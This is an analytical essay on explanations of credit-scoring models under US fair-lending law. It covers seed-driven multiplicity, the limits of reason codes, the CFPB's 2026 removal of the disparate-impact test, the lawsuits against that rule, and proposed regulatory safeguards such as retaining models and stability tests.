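Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. They think arbitrariness becomes a moral concern in special circumstances, above all when organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, in many settings. One system can replace thousands of people who used different criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. A person who fails the system's test may then be refused everywhere for the same arbitrary reason.

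On this view, refused applicants benefit when lenders each train their own models with their own seeds. Someone whom A refuses and B would approve can apply to the lender that uses B, much as Fischl found another car loan after GMAC refused him. Black and colleagues also count this variety as a benefit of model multiplicity. But if many lenders rely on one credit bureau's score, an arbitrary choice made in training the scoring model would affect the applicant at each of them. Even with separate seeds, lenders that train on the same bureau's files may share its errors, and a mistaken delinquency could lead to a refusal under every model.

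Black and colleagues argue that arbitrariness matters even when the applicant can go elsewhere, and they read the credit statutes as guarding against arbitrary decisions by private lenders in either case. They also cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as evidence of arbitrary scoring, but for Creel and Hellman the same spread could be a safeguard. It is unclear how much of the spread is due to the models, because the bureaus may hold different records on the same person.

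The disagreement is partly about how much harm a refusal does. An isolated arbitrary refusal does little harm if applying elsewhere has no drawbacks. But each new application can add an inquiry to the applicant's file, and inquiries count against applicants in many of the models discussed here. Someone who needs a car for work may also have to accept a worse loan while they look. So Creel and Hellman's view is most convincing for people with several good options, and refused applicants often have few.

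### Can the reason show that the refusal was wrong?

Many scholars expect explanations to help people contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that some derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest, which the GDPR states explicitly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's 2017 objection that an accurate account of which features counted isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest the decision, correct it or object.

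Freiesleben and colleagues consider a case in which an explanation tool indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That seems backwards, but the applicant can't conclude from it that the model has made a mistake, because the expectation that a larger loan hurts an application may be wrong. People usually assume that a higher income always helps, for instance, but very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment.

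Even when the applicant's expectation is right, the conflict shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near their case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for three common types of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME (which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one person), and Anchors (which finds a set of conditions under which the decision hardly ever changes). Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a nearby error is a reason to investigate, but not to reverse the decision.

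Their proofs don't cover Shapley values, the usual basis for reason codes. In a footnote, they say they think a counterfactual version of Shapley values does even worse, because it depends on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant. The same criticism applies to the Wells Fargo procedure, which replaces the applicant's features with those of a reference profile that may be very different. A strange reason on a notice can therefore reflect how the model treats a combination of features unlike the applicant's or anyone else's.

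Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision by the lender's own standards. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 of them, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

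But that is the chance before a model is drawn. The applicant already knows that the deployed model refused, so the refusal is wrong only if approval was correct, and the models' vote doesn't give the probability that it was. If the majority is usually right, the refusal is probably correct. The split shows that the lender's training process is unreliable for this applicant, which is a good reason to have an officer look at the file. It is a weaker reason for reversing the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, unless the models are evenly divided. It also doesn't help an applicant whom all 100 models refuse for different reasons.

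Wrong data give the applicant a stronger ground for contesting a refusal. If the applicant proves that an entry was false and the lender's own model approves the corrected application, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without rejecting its own model's decision. Notices help applicants find entries worth checking, but as the earlier example showed, whether the model approves the corrected application can depend on the seed.

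The last kind is evidence about things the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, with ideal models, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the lender has no model for the new information, so the applicant has to persuade a person, using the stated reason as a starting point. Under model A, the applicant in the earlier example might bring proof that a large debt ends next month, and under model B a letter confirming a raise. Either document could be a good reason to approve the loan, but the applicant would probably think to bring only the one that matched the notice.

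## Do stated reasons show that a lender did not discriminate?

Stated reasons don't show that a lender did not discriminate. An accurate notice can reveal that a lender counts sex or race against applicants, if that characteristic is one of the main factors in the decision. But it can't show whether a neutral factor such as income leads to more refusals in one group than in another, or whether an equally accurate model would have refused fewer people in that group. Until July 2026, Regulation B covered such cases through a separate test of a practice's effects. The CFPB has removed that test but kept the notice requirement.

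### What the duty to explain can deter

Lawmakers expected the duty to explain to deter discrimination. Because a lender may not omit a principal reason, one that marked women down for their sex would have to write "sex" in the notice or lie. Writing it would come close to admitting a violation, since the commentary, as amended by the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows no protected characteristic except age as a variable in a scoring system, and even age can't count against elderly applicants. Lying would add a false notice to the original violation.

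The threat does little to deter people who are willing to lie, as Citibank's employees were. It also works only if someone compares the notice with the model, which applicants can't do and federal examiners now rarely do.

A forbidden factor can also decide a case without appearing among the stated reasons. Suppose a lender denies applicants who score above 1.40, and four factors add 0.70, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10 to one applicant's score, for a total of 1.45. The 0.10 is a penalty for the applicant's sex. Without it, the lender would have approved the application, but a notice that lists only the three largest factors would omit the penalty.

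Whether stated reasons suggest discrimination also depends on which model the lender trained. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that make the same prediction for every person in the data, but one model's explanation rests on gender and the other's on income and tax payments. A lender that swapped the first for the second would remove the incriminating reason, gender, from its explanations without changing any of those decisions.

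### Neutral factors and proxies

A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic. Some proxies are odd enough that an accurate notice would expose them. If Citibank had truthfully given "surname" as its reason, applicants would have asked why. Other proxies look like ordinary credit factors. Earnest's models used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's school, and a notice citing that rate would seem sensible whether or not its use disadvantaged Black applicants more. A model can also infer group membership from several features together, even when none is a strong proxy alone.

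Testing whether a factor has unequal effects requires comparing outcomes across many applicants and knowing which group each belongs to. A notice concerns one person and doesn't mention groups. Even the lender often doesn't know applicants' race, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about it outside mortgage lending. Lenders therefore estimate the racial make-up of their applicant pool, typically from names and addresses.

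### Who chooses the explanation?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that after-the-fact explanations can't serve their legal purpose when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. One decision usually has several defensible explanations, and nothing in the model determines which is correct. The provider can therefore pick one that the recipient will find hard to challenge. Shanklin and colleagues likewise regard this ambiguity as especially serious in legal settings.

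A lender whose notices might become evidence in a discrimination case is in this position, and it has considerable discretion over which reasons to give. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, changing the reference group changed the leading reason for many applicants, so a lender that disliked one list of reasons could often produce another without lying.

One reply is that the lender should choose its reference profile, feature grouping and rule for joint effects before it scores anyone, then apply them to everybody. This would remove the worst of the problem, because the lender could no longer tailor a reason to a troublesome applicant, and an outsider could rerun the method to check. But the lender could still try several methods on last year's refusals and adopt the one that rarely lists an awkward factor. It could also still train any model it chose.

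### Same accuracy, different approval gaps

Suppose models A and B from the earlier example, with the same cut-off of 1.4, agree on all but 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants. Fifty of the 100 have low incomes and moderate debts. A typical one has a debt-to-income excess of 0.8, an income shortfall of 1.2 and an inquiries value of 0.6, which gives a score of 1.38 under A and 1.62 under B, so only A approves. The other fifty have higher incomes and heavier debts. A typical one has a debt-to-income excess of 1.2, an income shortfall of 0.8 and the same inquiries value, which swaps the two scores, so only B approves.

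If both sets of fifty repay equally often, the two models are equally accurate. But suppose that 30 of the low-income fifty belong to a minority group, compared with 10 of the others:

| Group | Applicants | Approved under A | Approved under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 600 (75%) | 620 (77.5%) |
| Minority | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 720 |

The gap in approval rates is 15 points under A and 27.5 under B. A low-income applicant refused by B would receive an accurate notice listing income and inquiries, with the same wording for either group. Even if the lender published every notice, nobody could tell from them that a different seed would have approved 20 more minority applicants.

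These figures are invented, although disagreement on 10% of decisions is within the range that Brunet and colleagues measured. If the two sets of fifty applicants had the same mix of groups, the approval gap would be the same under A and B, however many individual decisions changed. Black and colleagues note that individual differences often disappear in this way when added up by group. Multiplicity lets a lender reduce a disparity only if the people on whom the models disagree are unevenly divided between groups.

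### Less discriminatory alternatives

In the example, A is a less discriminatory alternative to B because it serves the lender's purpose as well with a smaller disparity. The term comes from the effects test. Under the old commentary, a lender could defend a practice with unequal effects if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by "means that are less disparate in their impact".

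To search for such an alternative, a lender varies the features, training records, model type and random seed, which Black and colleagues identify as sources of multiplicity. It then compares the candidates on predictive performance and the gap between groups. Choosing by accuracy alone is unlikely to find the candidate with the smallest gap, because the candidates are similarly accurate.

Black and colleagues warn that selecting on accuracy alone could mask intentional discrimination. A lender that wanted to exclude a group could run the same search, training many models and keeping the one that refused the most members of that group. It could defend that model as being as accurate as any other, and still send each applicant it refused an accurate notice of the reasons.

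Black and colleagues cite several studies in which developers made models fairer without making them less accurate. For real lenders, the most direct evidence comes from the alternative credit card models, described earlier, that CFPB staff built. The lenders are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how far those models reduced racial disparities.

Some of the apparent gain from any search will be luck. If a lender tries 100 seeds and keeps the model with the smallest gap between groups in its test data, the gap will probably be larger among next year's applicants. Testing that model on fresh records would show how much larger. An improvement that comes from a lucky seed also ends when the lender retrains, whereas one that comes from dropping a feature is more likely to last.

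### Is it discrimination to choose the fairer model?

The CFPB argues in its rule that liability for effects pushes lenders to look at outcomes by race and change their policies accordingly, which could mean treating people differently because of race. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports a similar objection from the industry, that New Jersey's rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

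Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to a particular one of several equally accurate models is a partial answer. It addresses the complaint of a majority applicant whom A refused and B would have approved, because a seed would otherwise have decided the outcome. But it doesn't fully answer the constitutional objection, which concerns why the lender chose A. Someone who thinks race must never influence a choice will object even when the alternative is a random draw. The case for A is stronger if the lender picks a model without race as an input and applies one formula to everyone, because it then never treats two applicants with the same file differently.

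### What the 2026 rule removed

The rule was published in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. It deleted a sentence in Regulation B stating that Congress had intended an effects test to apply to judgments of creditworthiness, along with the commentary explaining the test. It added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for an effects test. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes.

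The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not support claims based on effects. The Act only forbids discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, whereas the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under statutes whose text refers to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied solely on the legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB also thinks that liability for effects discourages innovation and burdens the developers and users of AI models, which could otherwise widen access to credit.

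The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Opponents pointed out that the Court has also allowed effects claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which has no such wording. The agency replied that a neighbouring provision of that Act protects appraisers who consider neutral factors, and would be pointless unless neutral factors could lead to liability. It argued that the exceptions in the credit statute only excuse direct use of a protected characteristic, such as age.

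Opponents also cited a provision that bases punitive damages partly on how far a violation was intentional, which seems to assume that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the provision could simply distinguish degrees of intent, citing *Fischl*, the BMW loan case, where the court had required malice or reckless disregard. That reply is strained, because a lender can break the Act's notice rules by mistake. But such mistakes would explain the provision without any effects test, so the provision gives the opponents little support.

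The courts have not settled whether the credit statute allows claims based on discriminatory effects. The Ninth Circuit accepted such claims in 1982, and the Fifth Circuit did so in a decision that the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed the statute allows them without deciding the issue. None of the four analysed the text in depth, so the CFPB's contrary reading could prevail, though it would follow nearly fifty years of a rule allowing these claims.

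### What the law still forbids

Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Under the new commentary, this includes using neutral criteria that work as proxies if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". The Citibank practice would still be unlawful.

A larger gap caused by a seed would not meet that standard, because nobody intends a seed's effects. If the lender trained only model B, the 20 extra refusals would give minority applicants no claim under the new reading. If it trained both models and picked B because B approved fewer minority applicants, that would be intentional discrimination, but the proof would be in the lender's development records, not its notices. Commenters objected that intent is especially hard to prove for AI models. The CFPB replied that the rule still covers proxies and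 pretexts, and that Congress chose any limits on the statute's coverage.

As a side effect, a lender that never measures its disparities creates no evidence that it knew about them. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

Many lenders will still measure disparities because effects matter under other laws. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing effects claims under the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict anti-discrimination rules, and one commenter on the rule expected banks' compliance programmes to change little. However, Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and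 others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing effects claims.

The change therefore matters most for card, car, student and small-business loans in states without their own effects rules. For these loans, a refused applicant's main federal protection is now the ban on intentional discrimination. The notice that supports this ban can reveal some intentional discrimination but hardly any discriminatory effects. An applicant could still ask a court to recognise an effects claim under the Act, since judges need not accept the CFPB's reading, but the lender could invoke the Act's protection for those who follow official rules in good faith.

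### The lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first suit in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the statute and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the agency skipped required procedures. They also challenge the acting director's appointment. The National Fair Housing Alliance complains that the public had only thirty days to comment, over Thanksgiving, and that the CFPB convened no small-business panel. The CFPB responds that the volume and detail of the comments showed that people had enough time.

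These plaintiffs first have to show that the rule injures them. According to Mayer Brown (2026), an organisation must prove direct interference with its core activities, and this is the most common obstacle. The Alliance says its work on reducing the risk of unequal effects will stop because lenders no longer have a reason to take part.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. This evidence supports the claim that discrimination persists, but mortgages are the loans for which federal law still allows effects claims.

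Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling yet. If the plaintiffs won only on procedural grounds, the court would restore the old wording without deciding whether the statute supports it, and the CFPB could propose the same change again.

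## What should regulators require beyond an explanation?

Regulators should start with two fairly inexpensive requirements. Lenders should keep every model that has decided applications, because nobody can check an old notice without the model behind it. They should also measure how often stated reasons change when they retrain a model, to show how large the problem is. A legal limit on how often reasons may change would be premature, because no published study has measured the rate at a real lender. Neither requirement would reveal discrimination, which regulators have to look for in the decisions themselves.

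### Keep the model that decided

An accurate reason for a decision describes the model that made it, so nobody can settle a dispute about the reason without that model. Suppose model A refused the applicant with the mistaken debt-to-income entry, and the lender has since replaced A with B. A would approve the corrected application, but B would refuse it. A lender that had kept only B might conclude that its accurate notice had been wrong.

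To reproduce a notice, the lender needs the model file, the applicant's inputs on the day of the decision, the code that calculated the features, the reference profile and the factor groups. Storing all this costs little, though keeping old software working takes some effort. Regulation B already requires lenders to keep an application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months, but it doesn't mention the model. Scores bought from vendors are harder to preserve. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, so the duty would have to cover vendors too.

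The Massachusetts attorney general obtained most of these records from Earnest in the 2025 settlement, and the EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems. Rules for old models are harder to set. A lender that refused someone because of a false entry should rescore the corrected application with the model that made the decision, but it may have retired that model because too many borrowers were defaulting. A rule could therefore limit the right to rescoring to a few months but require lenders to keep records for longer.

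### Commit to a procedure in advance

A record of the final model doesn't show how many other models the lender tried, or whether it chose this one to exclude a group or to avoid disclosing an awkward factor in its notices.

A dated plan, filed before training, would make this kind of selection harder to hide. It would state which data the lender will use, how many models it will train, how it will choose among them and how it will calculate the reasons for its decisions. A lender could still try out seeds in private and then file a plan that names its favourite. To prevent that, the plan could take the seed from a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the filing date.

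Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found that none required anyone to register a model-selection plan in advance. Black and colleagues suggest that lenders pick at random from models that meet documented criteria, which would require such a plan.

The main objection is that development rarely goes to plan. Developers find faults in the data, drop features and change settings. A strict plan would prevent useful corrections, and a vague one would permit anything. Letting developers amend the plan, with a date and a reason for each change, would deal with most of this. Filing the plan with the bank's own validators instead of a public register would protect commercial secrets, though outsiders would then have to trust the validators. The plan would only show that nobody chose the seed for its results, and the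 reasons would still vary from seed to seed.

### Test reasons across retrained models

Before deploying a model, a lender could retrain it with 20 other seeds, recalculate the notices for a sample of last year's refusals and count how many changed. A regulator could cap the share of notices that lose a principal reason when the seed changes, for example at 5%.

FinRegLab reports that some lenders already do something similar, checking whether similar applicants refused under one model receive the same reasons. A stability test would instead compare the reasons that different models give for refusing the same applicant. The extra computation is modest for boosted trees, as Caraker and colleagues' timings show, but explaining a transformer takes far longer.

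A tolerance is much harder to justify than the test, because the result depends heavily on what counts as a change. Brunet and colleagues measured far higher rates of change for lists of ungrouped features than the ceiling that Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation implies for the leading factor. With a 5% limit, the same lender might pass or fail depending on whether the regulator counted features or factors. Regulators also have no precedent to borrow. FinRegLab points out that the credit rules have no metric or threshold even for accuracy.

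Lenders could also pass the test without improving their explanations. They could turn off random sampling in boosted trees, which removes variation due to the seed but not variation due to new data. They could also merge factors until the notices were uninformative. The test should therefore redraw the training records as well as the seed, and use the factor groups that appear on real notices. For now, regulators would learn more by requiring lenders to report their results than by punishing them for bad results.

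### Tell applicants that a reason describes one model

A notice could say, "These reasons come from the model we used on 3 March. If you apply again, we may use a different model that weighs your information differently." This would correct the impression, which worried Hancox-Li, that the reasons are settled facts about the applicant. It would cost almost nothing, and credit bureaus must already warn people that a lender may use a different scoring model.

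The warning has two drawbacks. Some applicants might stop taking the reasons seriously and fail to check an incorrect entry. The warning would also help lenders defend themselves, because someone who cleared the debts on the notice and was refused again would find it harder to argue that the lender had misled them. A lender that adds the warning should also promise to reassess applicants with the original model if they correct a mistake.

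FinRegLab reports that some lenders test the wording of notices on consumers before using it. No one seems to have tested a warning like this, and a regulator should do so before requiring it.

### Offer a second review when models disagree

If the deployed model refuses an applicant whom many equivalent models would approve, the applicant has a reasonable claim to have the decision reviewed. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as evidence that can help overturn a decision. Colorado's rules will give some applicants a human review from January.

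The review need not be expensive. Suppose a lender receives a million applications, its equivalent models disagree about 5% of them, and the deployed model refuses half of those. Officers would have 25,000 files to review, which at 20 minutes each is about a year's work for five people. The number of files would grow with the number of models, because each extra model can only add disagreements, so the rule would have to fix how many models the lender trains.

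Not all of these applicants need a review. If every model puts an applicant within a point or two of the cut-off, an officer is unlikely to do better than the model. Review is more useful when the models' scores are far apart, because a payslip or a phone call might then settle a question the data leave open.

However, officers have their own biases. The Citibank employees who looked for Armenian surnames were reviewing applications by hand. A second review also does not help people whom every model rejects, but for different reasons, and they are probably the larger group.

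### Test outcomes directly

Regulators could also compare approval and repayment rates between groups instead of reading explanations. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, counting approvals by group would have revealed the gap in approval rates, which nobody could have learned from the notices.

Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr's warning about rent and employment records, reported by PYMNTS, supports such tests because a proxy can look like an ordinary credit factor. The Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center support effects-based law and, according to Rouzer, represent the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts suit against the CFPB's rule. The CFPB and the mortgage industry object that liability for outcomes pushes lenders to make choices based on race.

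Outcome tests have technical limits too. A gap in approval rates may reflect real differences in risk, so a regulator also needs to know who repaid. But lenders see repayment only for the people they approved, and only months or years later.

### Regulating a complex model through a simple explanation

Because outcomes arrive late, a regulator also needs something to check before a model goes into use. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study what a regulator can achieve if it sees only a simple summary of a complex model. The summary is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen features, with one coefficient for each. It describes the model as a whole rather than listing reasons for one applicant.

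Blattner and colleagues treat regulation as a game. The regulator first sets the coefficients that the summary must have, and the lender then builds any model, however complex, whose summary has those coefficients. The lender wants only accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller gap between groups.

They prove that the lender does best by adopting the required coefficients and keeping the rest of its preferred model:

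$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta^R+\big(f^L(x)-x_S'\beta^L\big)$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the chosen features, $\beta^R$ for the coefficients the regulator requires, $f^L$ for the model the lender would have built freely, and $\beta^L$ for the coefficients in that model's summary. The regulator controls the first term and the lender controls the part in brackets.

The alternative is to ban complex models and allow only ones that the regulator can understand completely. With the same chosen features in both cases, limits on the summary serve the regulator better when

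$$\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f^L-f^R-x_S'\beta)^2\big]<\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f^R-x_S'\beta)^2\big]$$

where $f^R$ is the regulator's ideal model. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that a few features can't capture. The right side is the part of the ideal model that they can't capture. So limits on the summary win when the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal model, and a ban on complexity makes sense only if the two sides want very different things or a simple model predicts nearly as well. If they differ only over which population matters most, a flexible model already suits both and no limit is needed.

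Most explanation tools summarize a model using the features that best describe it overall. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should instead use the features that best describe the disagreement. For gaps between groups, those are the features that best predict group membership.

Models A and B show why. Suppose that debt-to-income and income have a correlation of 0.9 and equal spread, that inquiries are unrelated to either, and that the summary can include only two features. A general summary would use inquiries and one of the correlated pair, say debt-to-income, which closely tracks income. Its coefficient on debt-to-income would be 1.17 for A and 1.11 for B, so the two models would look almost the same. But minority applicants in the earlier example were concentrated among people whose income shortfall was larger than their debt-to-income excess, so predicting group membership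 would take both features. A summary that used both would have coefficients of 0.9 on debt-to-income and 0.3 on income for A, and the reverse for B.

Blattner and colleagues then tested the approach on about 300,000 credit-bureau files, with 518 features, of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The researchers estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Each summary used five features.

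| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no limits | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Linear regression on five features | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Boosted trees, limits on a general summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, limits on a targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of repayment and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Both versions with limits were more accurate than the five-feature model and had a smaller gap, and the targeted summary almost eliminated the gap.

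The five-feature model is easy to beat, however. Logistic regression on all 518 features had an error of 0.0955, close to the unrestricted boosted trees, although a regulator could hardly take in 518 coefficients. Logistic regression on a single commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, the same as the boosted trees under the targeted limits. By this measure, the limits erased the lender's entire gain over buying a score. Blattner and colleagues consider the remaining accuracy good, but a lender that had paid to develop the model might disagree. This test also covered only people who had opened a card, so it is weak evidence about applicants whom lenders normally refuse. A second test, about losses in a bad economy, added 50,000 people whose card applications had been rejected, but Blattner and colleagues had to assume when those people would default.

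This kind of regulation would do little about variation across seeds. Limits would fix the summary's coefficients on five features for every seed, but a new seed could still shift weight among the other 513. The theory also assumes that the lender and regulator want different things, but neither has a reason to prefer one seed over another.

Blattner and colleagues see outcome tests as a complement to such limits. A regulator that fines lenders for bad results can't easily tell a bad model from bad luck, so relying on fines alone might make lenders too cautious. Blattner and colleagues also suggest that regulators could oversee how lenders produce a model as well as the finished model. That oversight would cover the advance plan described earlier.

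### What existing duties cover

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the April 2026 guidance, which replaced guidance from 2011. It describes practices that would fit several of these proposals. Validators should assess and document the main modelling choices, and may compare a model with others. Developers may test alternative assumptions and methods. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models.

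But these validation practices are not strictly duties, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticize a bank for ignoring it alone, although they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The inventory covers models in development or in use, whereas many disputes concern retired ones. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank could decide that unstable reasons are not a model risk unless they expose it to legal claims. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover lenders that aren't banks.

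The same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. It also announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The agencies could use that request to ask how often reasons change when banks retrain their models. States can also act. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that state banking regulators have given banks a clearer view of how examiners may assess AI.

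| Proposal | Possible under current law | Would need a new rule or statute |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model versions | Banks can keep retired models, and settlements can require it | A duty on all lenders and score vendors to keep models |
| Advance plan | Banks can write one for their own validators | Registration with a regulator |
| Stability test | Examiners can ask for results when they review a model | A binding tolerance |
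| Statement that reasons describe one model | Lenders can add it to notices | Compulsory wording |
| Second review | Lenders can offer it, and Colorado's rules will require it in some cases | A federal right to it |
| Outcome tests | Lenders can test themselves, and effects claims still cover mortgages and some states | A federal effects standard for other loans, unless a court restores it |

Colorado's AI law, as Crosman describes it, shows that a legislature can add duties without waiting for federal agencies. A state could similarly add a duty to keep the model.

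### The case for leaving the rules alone

The strongest argument against new rules is that notices already help applicants find data errors. For that purpose, an explanation only needs to be accurate about the deployed model, even if training with a different seed would have changed the explanation.

New duties would also cost money, and much of the cost would be the same whatever the lender's size. A large bank can spread the cost of stability tests over millions of applications, but a small lender might replace its own model with a vendor's score. More people would then depend on a single model and the seed used to train it. Creel and Hellman think arbitrary decisions do the most harm in this situation.

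When US regulators asked banks about their use of machine learning in 2021, some banks feared the request would lead to rules that stifled new models, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*. A binding tolerance could have that effect, because the safest way to pass would be to use a simpler model. The loss of accuracy would depend on how much simpler the model was. In Blattner and colleagues' data, logistic regression on every feature had an error 2% higher than that of boosted trees, while linear regression on five features had an error 18% higher. With the five-feature model, lenders would refuse more people who would have repaid and approve more who would default.

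Harker takes a middle position, arguing that examiners can use the tools they already have. That works only if regulators conduct examinations, and the CFPB now conducts far fewer of them.

These objections are good reasons not to impose a tolerance or a universal second review yet. They are much weaker against requiring lenders to keep old models, because correcting an error helps the applicant only if the lender can rescore the application with the model that refused it. Regulators could also exempt small lenders from stability tests. Morrison Foerster explains that the OCC's new framework already directs examiners to fit their reviews to a bank's size and the importance of the model's use. Nobody has shown that unstable reasons harm many borrowers, but lenders don't have to collect the figures needed to find out.
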